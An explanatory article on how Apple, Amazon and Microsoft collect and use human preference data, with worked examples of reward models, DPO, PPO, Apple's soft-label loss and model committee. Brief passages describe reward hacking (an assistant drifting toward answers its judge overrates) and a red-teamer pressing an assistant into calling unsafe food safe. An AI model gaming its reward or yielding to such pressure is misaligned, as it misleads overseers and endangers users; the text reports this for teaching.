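# Human preference data in the Apple, Amazon Nova and Microsoft Phi model reports

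## What preference data is and which reports describe it

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a grader judged better. A prompt is whatever a user types into an AI assistant. Companies that build assistants collect this data by showing people a prompt with answers written by a language model, and they use the choices to train the model further. Outsiders learn about this work mainly from the technical reports that companies release with new models. Apple has published reports on the models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features in its phones and computers. Amazon has published them on Nova, the family of models it offers through its cloud service. Microsoft has published them on Phi, a series of models that in some cases fit on a smartphone. Engineers write these reports for other engineers and pass quickly over several ideas that a newcomer needs first.

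### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first pre-trained on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Apple's 2024 server model processed 6.3 trillion tokens in the main phase of pre-training alone, according to Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.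 *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, recommends further training both because base models mainly continue text and because they reproduce the misinformation and abuse in their training text.

Post-training is everything done to a model after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now only on prompts followed by good answers. Each example shows one acceptable answer, but not what a worse answer looks like or how much worse it would be. Good examples also take a lot of work to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. Training on comparisons uses such judgments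 and works on the answer as a whole, while SFT works token by token.

### One prompt, two answers

For example, a prompt might be "Can I eat rice that I left on the counter overnight?" After SFT, the model can produce many different answers because it picks its tokens partly at random. An engineer runs it twice on this prompt. Answer A is to throw the rice away, since bacteria may have left a toxin that survives reheating. Answer B is to eat the rice, provided it is steaming hot. A grader reads both and marks A as better. That choice is a comparison label, and the stored record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

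The company wants a lesson that carries over to prompts no grader has ever seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model provides it: a second model, trained on preference data, that gives any answer a number predicting how much people would like it. Engineers often build one by taking the SFT model and adding a layer on top that puts out a single number. The difficulty is that graders never supplied numbers. They supplied choices, so the engineers need a rule that connects the two, and the popular one is the Bradley-Terry model:

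$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, the probability that a grader prefers A is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as rewards of 101 and 100. A reward therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers often shift the scale so that the average is zero.

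Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the graders' choices. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ stands for the preferred answer and $l$ for the rejected one. Suppose the untrained reward model gives the correct answer about the rice 0.2 and the dangerous one 0.5. Its predicted probability of the grader's actual choice is then 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. If training moves the scores to 0.9 and −0.1, the gap becomes 1, the probability 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Training also widens the gap less strongly as the predicted probability rises, because the strength is one minus that probability, which falls here from 0.57 to 0.27. A pair that the reward model already orders correctly and with confidence therefore barely changes the model.

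The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption that every answer has one hidden reward and that graders' choices are noisy readings of it. If 73 of 100 graders prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted gap between the two answers' rewards is about 1, whether 73 graders are certain of A and 27 are certain of B, or each grader would pick A 73% of the time. The model also can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These limits hardly matter for factual questions, but they can matter a good deal for questions of tone or taste, where one number has to represent people who want different things.

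### What PPO and DPO do with the label

Training the reward model leaves the assistant unchanged. The standard reinforcement learning algorithm for updating the assistant is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The assistant writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, in steps small enough to keep training stable. No person looks at the new answers, so the rice label affects the assistant only through whatever general pattern the reward model learned from it.

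Left alone, this process would drift towards odd texts that happen to score well, because a reward model is only reliable on answers resembling those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the SFT model, which they call the reference. The score that PPO works with is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference, and $\beta$ sets how much straying costs. Say a new answer about the rice earns a reward of 1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the assistant has become twice as likely to write that answer as the reference was, the penalty is 0.07. If it has become 3,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.8 and more than half of the reward is gone.

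Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same goal, high reward minus the penalty, and used a known fact about it: for any reward function one can write down the ideal assistant. Its probability for an answer is the reference's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divided by a term that depends only on the prompt. Run backwards, the equation gives the reward in terms of the two probabilities. The awkward prompt-only term is the same for both answers, so it cancels as soon as one takes the difference that Bradley-Terry requires. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

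$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training averages it over the dataset. On the first step the assistant and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the formula gives the grader's choice a probability of 0.5. Each update makes "throw it away" more likely and "steaming hot" less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability reaches 0.73 when, for instance, the preferred answer is 55 times as likely as under the reference and the rejected one is about 1/400 as likely. Small shifts in each token can produce ratios this large because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. As with the reward model, pairs that the assistant still orders wrongly get the largest updates.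 Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The two methods can take identically structured datasets. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that PPO trains the assistant on answers the current model has just written, while DPO uses a fixed set that existed before training began. This makes DPO simpler and means it needs less computation, but it can correct only the kinds of mistake that already appear in the stored pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found in experiments that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Their models had up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is about the scale of Apple's 3-billion-parameter phone model. The result is weaker evidence for larger systems such as Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion.

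All three companies have used variants of these methods. Amazon (2025) lists both DPO and PPO for its first Nova models, after SFT and reward model training. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes SFT followed by DPO. Apple kept the reward model but replaced PPO with an algorithm that compares the reward of each sampled answer with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, called a leave-one-out baseline.

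### Four things that reports call human data

When a company says that people helped train its model, it can truthfully mean quite different kinds of work. The prompt about the rice can be used to tell them apart.

Written example answers, which Apple calls demonstration data, are people's own replies to prompts and are used for SFT. For its 2024 models, Apple collected dialogues with system-level and task-level instructions and judged them on helpfulness, harmlessness, presentation and accuracy. Amazon used "instruction-demonstration pairs", some with images, and made a separate multilingual set to teach responsible behaviour. Apple (2025) combined human-written demonstrations with synthetic data, which is text generated by models, for SFT.

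A comparison records which answer the grader chose, in this case the one that warned against the rice. The grader writes no new text, and the choice is used to train the reward model or used directly in DPO. In Apple's 2024 account, annotators "compare and rank two model responses for the same prompt". Amazon uses the term "human preference data" and added a reward model specifically for its responsible-AI goals. Companies also use comparisons to evaluate trained models, so a report's mention of human comparisons does not by itself show that the labels were used in training.

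In what Apple calls single-sided grading, a rater scores one quality of one answer without reference to any other answer. The answer that recommended steaming hot rice might get the highest score for presentation and the lowest for factuality, a difference that a choice between the two answers doesn't record. In 2024, Apple's raters graded instruction following, safety, factuality and presentation while they compared answers, and Apple used these grades in training by changing the reward model's loss to include them.

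Red-team findings come from people who try to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can fix the problem. A red-teamer might write that her family has always eaten rice left out overnight, and press the assistant until it agrees that this is safe. The finding consists of the prompt that worked and the bad answer, with no comparison between answers. To use it for training, someone has to supply a good answer, which can serve alone as an SFT example or be paired with the bad answer as the preferred response. Amazon collected examples similar in meaning to the weaknesses its red teams had found, for later rounds of SFT and RLHF. Microsoft built datasets to address specific risks that its AI Red Team had reported, and used them for SFT or preference training, depending on which worked better.

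Preference data can come from models as well as people. A model can write one or both of the answers, and a judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares answers, can supply the label. When preparing safety data for Phi-3, Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4 to regenerate some answers in public datasets. Whether people or models wrote the answers and whether people or models chose between them are therefore separate questions when reading a report.

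### The reports by date

Ten of the documents below are technical reports or papers, and one is a web post. Some come with a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and how its developer tested it.

- April 2024: Microsoft's technical report on Phi-3.
- July 2024: Microsoft's separate paper on safety training for Phi-3, which in its later form also covers the Phi-3.5 models of August 2024.
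- 29 July 2024: Apple's technical paper on its first generation of foundation models, which Apple had introduced on 10 June. Apple posted a second version on 27 May 2026.
- December 2024: Amazon's technical report and model card for the first Nova models, which also circulates as a preprint from 2025.
- December 2024: Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4.
- March 2025: Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4-mini.
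- April 2025: Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4-reasoning.
- April 2025: Amazon's technical report and model card for Nova Premier.
- 17 July 2025: Apple's technical report on its second generation, a date that Apple (2025) gives in an update to its announcement.
- December 2025: Amazon's technical report on Nova 2.
- 8 June 2026: Apple's post on its research site about its third generation. Apple promised a technical report "later this summer", and none appears to have followed by early October 2026.

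## Comparisons and single-sided grades: what Apple's graders record

For the models that Apple described in July 2024, graders chose between two answers, recorded how much better the preferred one was, and gave single-sided grades. Apple built both the degree of preference and the grades into the reward model's loss.

### What one record holds

Each comparison record contains a prompt, which can include earlier turns of a conversation, and two answers. The grader picks the better answer and rates it as negligibly better, slightly better, better or significantly better than the other. The format has no value for a tie. Apple doesn't say whether graders who saw no difference had to pick a side or whether it left those pairs out of training.

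Each answer also gets four single-sided grades. The grader reports a major issue, a minor issue or no issue for instruction following, truthfulness and harmlessness, and rates verbosity as too verbose, too short or just right. With eight grades for the two answers, a choice and a preference level, each record has ten labels. These can combine in 52,488 ways (2 × 4 × 3⁸), compared with two for a choice between A and B alone.

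Apple's account of data collection includes presentation among the grades, but its account of the reward model has conciseness instead. Perhaps the graders answered a broad question about presentation and Apple kept only the part about length, or perhaps presentation was a separate question that the reward model never used.

The grading questions also influence the comparison. A grader who has just marked an answer as untruthful will probably be less inclined to prefer it for its fluent style. Apple says it emphasised its own "values and standards" while collecting the labels, so the recorded preferences reflect Apple's criteria and may differ from what graders would have preferred without them.

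Apple doesn't say who wrote the prompts that graders saw. It says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private personal data or their interactions with its products, which rules out the most obvious source of realistic prompts.

### When both answers are bad

The difference between a comparison and a grade is easiest to see when neither answer is any good. Suppose a grader gets the prompt about rice left out overnight, and both answers recommend eating it. Answer B, as before, is to eat the rice if it is steaming hot. Answer C is to eat it cold, because cooked rice keeps for days on the counter. Both ignore the toxin, but reheating at least kills living bacteria, so the grader prefers B. The record might look like this:

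| Label | Answer B (steaming hot) | Answer C (cold) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | preferred, slightly better | rejected |
| Instruction following | no issue | no issue |
| Verbosity | just right | just right |
| Truthfulness | major issue | major issue |
| Harmlessness | major issue | major issue |

The first row would be the same if both answers were excellent and one were slightly better phrased. Only the grades show that both answers could make someone ill. The Bradley-Terry model can't recover this from the comparison because it uses only the difference between the two rewards.

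Other comparisons can supply the missing information. Suppose another grader compares answer B with answer A, which says to throw the rice away, and marks A as significantly better. Training on that comparison pushes the reward model to score B far below A, and C lower still. But this works only if someone has compared a good answer with a bad one, on this prompt or a similar one. Two answers from the same model can easily contain the same mistake.

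Grades have the opposite weakness. B and C have identical grades in the table, so judging by the grades alone, it wouldn't matter which one a person follows. Three values per quality are too coarse to separate two answers with the same kind of fault, or two good answers that differ in tone, but the comparison picks up these differences.

### A loss that uses the degree of preference

The ordinary reward model loss, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, ignores how strongly the grader preferred one response. A wider gap between the two rewards always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart even when the grader barely saw a difference. This causes trouble in reinforcement learning, which trains the assistant to score highly on the reward model. If a trivial improvement in wording produces as large a gap as the removal of a dangerous error, the assistant is rewarded equally for both.

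Apple's replacement is a soft-label loss:

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -p \log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_l - r_w)$$

Here $p$ is a target probability that depends on the preference level. When $p = 1$, the second term disappears, leaving the ordinary loss. For any lower $p$, the second term grows as the gap widens and eventually outweighs the first.

The gap at which the loss is lowest follows from its slope. If $\Delta$ is the gap $r_w - r_l$, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. It is zero when the predicted probability equals the target, which happens at

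$$\Delta = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Apple set $p$ to 0.65 for a negligibly better answer, so the best gap is $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or 0.62. It set $p$ to 0.95 for a significantly better answer, so the best gap is $\log 19$, or 2.94. The targets in the table are Apple's, and the other columns follow from the formula.

| Preference level | Target $p$ | Gap with the lowest loss | Effect of training on a pair with a gap of 1 |
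|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | widens it strongly |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | widens it |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | widens it very little |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | narrows it |

When a grader calls one answer negligibly better, Apple's loss is 0.693 if the reward model gives both answers the same reward. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.647 when the preferred answer's reward is 0.62 higher. At a gap of 2.94 it is 1.08, which is worse than the loss for equal rewards. The ordinary loss at that gap would be 0.05, and further training would still widen the gap. Apple's loss never reaches zero for any of the four levels, because even a perfect fit keeps the uncertainty in the target.

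If 100 graders judge the same pair, 65 preferring the first answer and 35 the second, and the company trains on all 100 labels with the ordinary loss, the total loss is exactly 100 times Apple's loss with a target of 0.65. Apple's method therefore treats one grader's "negligibly better" like a 65 to 35 vote, and "significantly better" like a 95 to 5 vote. Asking one person how much better an answer is is much cheaper than asking 100 people to choose between two answers.

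The targets are also an assumption. Apple calls them hyperparameters, meaning settings that engineers choose rather than values that the model learns, and gives no evidence that graders split 65 to 35 on such pairs. Two graders with the same opinion may also choose different labels, one saying "significantly better" and a more cautious one saying "better". The formula would then try to fit a gap of 2.94 for the first and 1.73 for the second.

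Meta's graders for Llama 2 used a similar four-degree scale. Meta built the degree of preference into the loss as a margin, so the loss becomes small only when the preferred answer outscores the other by a set amount, which is larger for stronger preferences. Unlike Apple's loss, a margin loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. Apple reports that its own method worked better but gives no figures for the comparison.

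Independent evidence on soft labels is mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help the reward model tell similar answers apart. A margin helped slightly, so the researchers added one for all their data. Soft labels did make the reward model learn less from ambiguous and incorrect preferences, while it did better on normal pairs. They may therefore be more useful for protecting against doubtful choices than for separating similar answers. The study doesn't settle whether Apple's loss was the better option for Apple, whose targets came from the degrees of preference its graders recorded.

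### Grades as a regularization term

Apple used the single-sided grades to regularize its reward model. Regularization adds something to training that restrains what a model learns, usually so that it works better on new cases. The reward model turns the prompt and the answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents them. Five small components, called heads, take this embedding as input. One calculates the reward, and each of the other four predicts one of the grader's grades by giving a probability to each of its three values.

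The regularization loss adds up how badly these four heads predict the grades of both answers:

$$L_{\text{regu}} = \sum_{g} \Big[ \text{CE}\big(u_g(x,y_w),\, z_{g,w}\big) + \text{CE}\big(u_g(x,y_l),\, z_{g,l}\big) \Big]$$

The sum runs over instruction following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness. The output of the head for quality $g$ is $u_g$, and $z_g$ is the grader's grade. Cross-entropy (CE) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct grade. If the truthfulness head gives a probability of 0.2 to "major issue" for answer B, and the grader reported a major issue, that term is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the term falls to 0.22. Cross-entropy treats the three grades as unordered categories. That suits verbosity, where "too verbose" and "too short" are opposite faults. For truthfulness, it means that when the correct grade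 is "major issue", the loss is no higher for predicting "no issue" than for predicting "minor issue".

The complete loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ranking}} + \lambda L_{\text{regu}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the grades. Apple's explanation for why this helps is that the grades lead to a better embedding. In the example, the choice of B over C gives the reward model no reason to register that both answers are false. The truthfulness grades do, because the truthfulness head can only predict "major issue" if the embedding holds some sign of the error. The reward head works from the same embedding. If false answers lost to true ones in other records, it can learn to lower the reward whenever that sign is present, and so give low rewards to both B and C. This is an indirect route. No part of the loss says that an answer with a major issue must have a low reward, and in reinforcement learning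 Apple used only the reward and left the four predicted grades aside.

Apple reports that the grades improved the reward model's accuracy, but not by how much, and it doesn't give the value of $\lambda$, which sets the grades' weight in the loss. An untrained head that spreads its probability evenly over three grades has a cross-entropy of 1.10, so the eight terms add up to 8.8. The ranking loss for a pair with equal rewards is 0.69. At the start of training, the grades would therefore make up most of the loss if $\lambda$ were 1, but only a small part if it were 0.01.

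Apple kept this term for its second generation of models, described in 2025. Apple trained the reward model with a preference loss and used single-sided grades as regularization, this time on pairs that included images as well as text. The company didn't mention soft labels or target probabilities, so it isn't clear whether it still used the four targets from 2024.

### How often graders disagree

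The soft-label loss assumes that graders will disagree about close calls. A year after introducing it, Apple reported that graders' preferences differed on about 20 to 30% of the data in random samples of its preference data. The prompts in these cases are "usually subjective, difficult, and/or obscure". Graders also tended to have trouble agreeing when they found it hard to judge the answers' overall helpfulness, which was not among the four grades of 2024.

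Apple gives one figure for all disagreement between graders, though disagreement can mean different things for different prompts. Two graders who compare toasts for a retirement party may disagree because one likes jokes, and neither is wrong. Two graders who disagree about proofs of a difficult theorem can't both be right if only one proof is valid, and a mathematician could settle the matter. Enough library research could also settle a disagreement about an obscure historical question. More careful grading would therefore reduce disagreement about the proofs and the history, but not about the toasts.

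The finding also limits how accurate a reward model can be, where accuracy is the share of new pairs on which it gives the higher reward to the answer a grader preferred. Suppose that two graders label every pair independently and choose opposite answers on 25% of them, the middle of Apple's range. At one extreme, all the disagreement comes from toss-ups, where each grader is equally likely to choose either answer. Two graders differ on half of the toss-ups, so half of all pairs would be toss-ups. A perfect reward model would then match a grader on every clear pair and half of the toss-ups, or 75% of all pairs. At the other extreme, every pair is equally uncertain. About 85% of graders would then choose the more popular answer on each pair, so a perfect reward model would match a grader about 85% of the time.

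Apple's remark that certain kinds of prompt cause most of the trouble suggests the lower figure. For 20 to 30%, the same calculation puts the ceiling between 70% and 89%. A reward model that agrees with graders on 80% of new pairs could therefore be about as good as the data allow, or have plenty of room to improve.

This was a practical problem for Apple because, in the reinforcement learning it described in 2025, rules could check the answers to mathematics prompts, but the reward for general text prompts came from the reward model. Apple calls the reward model's accuracy critical for those general prompts, so it chose prompts by how consistent their preference labels were with their helpfulness judgements.

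### Sample sizes and agreement statistics

Apple's two accounts of RLHF omit most of the numbers needed to judge the preference data. The 2024 account doesn't give the number of records, prompts or graders, and in the 2025 account Apple says only that it collected "a large volume" of text and image pairs. Apple did publish some sizes for other training data, such as the 12,000 examples in its 2024 synthetic coding set.

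Apple also doesn't say how many people judged each pair. If one person did, each record depends on that person's judgment alone. If several did, Apple must have had some rule for conflicting labels, such as keeping the majority's choice or training on all of them. Apple doesn't say how often graders used each preference level either. If most labels were "negligibly better", most of the data would push the reward model towards small score differences between responses.

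Apple also gives no sample size for the 20 to 30% figure, which makes its precision hard to judge. If the true rate were 25%, chance would often produce results anywhere from 17 to 33% in a sample of 100 pairs, while the likely range for 1,000 pairs would be about 22 to 28%. Apple's range might reflect sampling error or real differences between samples, for example between languages. It is also unclear whether graders "differ" only when they choose opposite answers, or also when both prefer the same answer but one calls it "better" and the other "slightly better".

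Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, because two people flipping coins would agree on about half of all pairs. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If Apple's figure refers to two graders who choose opposite answers, and each answer position wins about half the time, it corresponds to a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6, which is well above chance but still well below reliable agreement. Apple gives no such statistic. It also doesn't report whether graders disagreed more often on pairs marked "negligibly better" than on pairs marked "significantly better", which would have shown whether its target probabilities were reasonable.

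Apple posted a second version of the 2024 report in May 2026, but the listed file size stayed at 19,292 kilobytes, so Apple probably added little. Apple appears not to have published its promised report on the third generation yet.

### Press accounts of the grading instructions

Most of what outsiders know about the instructions given to graders comes from leaks. In April 2025, Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarised a confidential 170-page Apple document titled "Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor" and dated 27 January. The outlet got the document from an anonymous source, and Apple had not replied to its request for comment by publication. Search Engine Land suspected that the document was for Apple Intelligence but couldn't rule out Siri.

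The procedure it describes closely resembles the 2024 record format. Raters assess the user's request, rate each answer by itself, and then compare the answers. The single-answer ratings cover instruction following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and satisfaction, mostly on three-point scales. Under the guidelines, an answer can miss a requested word count by 5% and still count as fully following the instructions. If the user has supplied a text to work from, an answer that adds a correct fact from elsewhere is "not truthful". Raters also check whether an answer suits the user's country, so calling football "soccer" in an answer to a British user is a fault.

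Raters score overall satisfaction on four levels, and the rating tool blocks the highest one if the rater has found the answer slightly harmful, badly written or not fully truthful. Raters must rank truthful and safe answers above misleading or harmful ones, however well written the latter are. But Search Engine Land also reports that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. The last two instructions are compatible if the second applies only when both answers are acceptable, but a hurried rater could easily read them differently.

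The comparison has four degrees, as in Apple's report, but the lowest is "Same", for two answers that are equally strong or equally weak. The lowest degree in Apple's 2024 format was "negligibly better", with a target of 0.65. A target of 0.5 would suit a tie because it pulls the two rewards together. If Apple instead treated "Same" as "negligibly better", the reward model would learn a small preference that the rater never expressed.

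Under harmfulness, the guidelines list categories such as hate speech, encouragement of suicide and false medical claims. They also list anything related to Apple's brand, including news about the company, its people and its products. If graders applied the same definition to the harmlessness grades used in training, those grades would partly measure Apple's interests, and a reward model trained on them would learn to score responses partly by those interests.

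It isn't certain that Apple's graders used the leaked guidelines. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to 23 September 2024, version 3.2 to 11 November and version 3.3 to 27 January 2025, and found no large changes between them. All three are later than Apple's July 2024 report, so we can't tell from them exactly what the graders for the first generation read. Version 3.3 came out about six months before the report on the second generation and could have applied to its data, but Apple had not confirmed this to either outlet.

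In September 2025, Politico reported on guidelines used by Transperfect, an Apple subcontractor in Barcelona with about 200 people on this work. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy*, Politico compared the 2024 guidelines with a March 2025 update and concluded that the changes seemed intended to please the Trump administration. Apple and Transperfect both denied any change of policy. AppleInsider was sceptical of Politico's reading, but noted that neither company had denied that the guidelines change regularly. Transperfect's president, Phil Shawe, called the claims "completely false", as 9to5Mac reported, and said the company had received more than 70 updates in the past year, none of which changed any policy. Politico pointed out that he didn't specify which claims he meant.

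Shawe's defence leaves open whether the labels are consistent. With more than 70 updates in a year, two graders who judged the same pair a few months apart may have worked from different instructions, even if each update only clarified a rule. A reward model trained on both labels can't distinguish this from a difference of opinion. Apple's accounts of its reward models don't mention changes to the instructions.

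Working conditions may also affect the grades. In *This is Capitalism* (2026), a data worker named Luciana draws on interviews with colleagues and her own experience at outsourcing companies in Spain that serve Apple. She describes monotony, a sense of futility and intense pressure to meet productivity targets that she calls impossible. Her account is critical, and she also writes about how the workers resist. It doesn't measure the quality of the labels, but the prompts on which Apple's graders disagreed were often difficult or obscure, and graders who have to hurry are least likely to get those right.

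## Choosing what to compare: Apple's model committee and prompt selection

Graders can judge only the answers they are shown. In 2024, Apple described how it chose the models that write those answers, and in 2025 it described how it chose the prompts used in the assistant's reinforcement learning.

### Why comparisons go out of date

Suppose graders compared an early model's answers about rice left out overnight, and that model often said the rice was safe to eat. From their choices, the reward model learned to score answers that say to throw the rice away above answers that say it is safe. A newer model always says to throw the rice away, but it now cites a government study that doesn't exist. No grader has compared an answer containing an invented study with one that doesn't, so the reward model hasn't been trained to score them differently. If the good answers in the old data tended to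 cite sources, the reward model may even score the answer with the invented study higher.

The old labels are still correct, but they concern a mistake that the newer model no longer makes. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it keeps moving the assistant's answers away from the ones graders saw. The penalty for straying from the SFT model slows this but doesn't prevent it.

A reward model can do well on stored comparisons and still be a poor guide in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes experiments with language models that act as judges and write out a verdict. The researchers trained one such judge to reason before its verdict, then used it to train an assistant. The assistant's Elo rating rose to 803 but had fallen to 501 by training step 460, when an assistant trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. The drop is consistent with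 the first assistant drifting towards answers that its judge overrated, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Trained judges that gave a verdict without reasoning kept their advantage throughout. In a separate test, the judge that was most accurate on fixed data was not the best one to train against.

### The iterative teaching committee

Apple called its 2024 answer to this problem the iterative teaching committee, or iTeC. It listed the need to keep refreshing preference data among the most important lessons of its work on RLHF. The method is a cycle:

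1. Engineers assemble a model committee from the most promising recent models and the best models of earlier rounds. The recent models come from different training methods: SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and its variants, and online reinforcement learning.
2. Graders compare pairs of answers sampled from the committee.
3. Apple updates the reward model with the new batch of comparisons.
4. Apple trains a new set of models, again with several methods.
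5. Engineers form a new committee, and the cycle starts again.

Rejection sampling is the simplest of these methods after SFT. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model then trains to imitate the highest-scoring answer. It learns nothing from the other answers, whereas DPO and reinforcement learning also make bad answers less likely.

The variety matters because two answers from one model often share a fault, while models trained in different ways are more likely to have different faults. One model in the committee may cite a nonexistent study about rice while another gives the same advice without it, and a grader's choice between them supplies the label that the old data lacked. The older models probably help too, because a comparison with last round's friendlier model can reveal that a new training run has made the assistant curt.

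Meta mixed its sources of answers before Apple did. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes how Meta's graders for Llama 2 wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from different variants of the model. Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

Apple doesn't say how many models were in a committee, how many rounds it ran, how many comparisons each round produced or how it decided which models were promising. To choose between versions of its SFT models, it used automatic benchmarks and had the reward model pick the best of several answers, to see how much reinforcement learning could still add. If Apple chose committee members in a similar way, the committees would tend to include models that the reward model overrated. That could be useful, because graders would see the overrated answers and their labels would correct the next reward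 model.

### Committee distillation

The committee also produced training data that no grader looked at. This data was for distillation, in which one model learns by imitating the output of another, its teacher. Apple chose a teacher for each prompt separately instead of using the best model on the committee for all of them. It sampled several answers from every model on the committee, scored them with the latest reward model and kept the answer with the highest score.

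Here is an invented example with three models and three prompts. Each number is the reward of that model's best answer.

| Prompt | Rejection sampling model | DPO model | Reinforcement learning model | Teacher for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a restaurant bill five ways with a 12% tip | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Reinforcement learning model |
| Turn an angry complaint into a polite 50-word email | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Rejection sampling model |
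| Can I eat rice left out overnight? | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | DPO model |
| Average | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 with all three teachers |

If Apple had to pick one teacher, it would pick the reinforcement learning model, which has the highest average, 1.10. The student would then learn from that model's mediocre email and its answer about the rice, which was the worst of the three. Choosing the best answer to each prompt raises the average to 1.40 and uses answers from all three models.

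The first two rows reflect what Apple found. Methods that learn from bad examples as well as good ones, such as DPO and online reinforcement learning, did more for reasoning skills such as mathematics. Rejection sampling was more effective for following instructions and for writing, so a single teacher would have been weaker at one or the other.

The answer with the highest reward is often one that the reward model overrates, because every reward contains some error. If four answers are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the top score will be too high by about 0.5 on average. With twelve answers, four from each of three models, it will be too high by about 0.8. A larger committee therefore provides more good answers to choose from but also more chances to choose wrongly. Updating the reward model on the committee's answers should reduce this error, because graders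 will have judged answers of the same kind.

Apple used committee distillation to pass the benefits of RLHF on to models of all sizes. It found that data quality mattered much more than quantity for large models, while small models improved a great deal with more prompts. The final 3-billion-parameter phone model trained on more than a million answers from the committee. If four models had each written four answers to every prompt, they would have written 16 million to yield a million. The graders' preferences affected this data only through the reward model that selected it.

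Apple credits iTeC, together with its reinforcement learning algorithm, with "significant model quality improvements", but it gives no figures for training with and without a committee, so outsiders have only its description of what it learned. Apple did report that kind of comparison for an earlier stage of training. A small model pre-trained from scratch scored 34.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while one made by shrinking and distilling a larger model scored 49.3%.

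Apple's 2025 account of RLHF doesn't mention a committee. In its June 2026 post on the third generation, Apple says only that it combined SFT with "multi-stage reinforcement learning". Apple still used some form of distillation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, calling the new models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". This suggests that Google's Gemini served as a teacher, but it's unclear whether Apple's own models did too.

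### Choosing prompts by cohesion

By 2025, Apple was also selecting the prompts for reinforcement learning. The reward model is likely to be least reliable where graders disagreed, so Apple looked for prompts that graders had labeled consistently.

Apple trained a second reward model and used it only to select prompts. The model has extra heads that capture what Apple calls cohesion. Two measures compare a grader's two kinds of label with the model's predictions.

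The model predicts how helpful each answer is overall, and a comparison label has ranking cohesion if the grader preferred the answer with the highest prediction. Suppose the model predicts a helpfulness of 0.9 for "throw the rice away" and 0.3 for "steaming hot". The grader preferred the former, so the label is cohesive. For a retirement toast, the model might predict 0.6 for a funny version and 0.7 for a solemn one. If the grader preferred the funny toast, the label is not cohesive.

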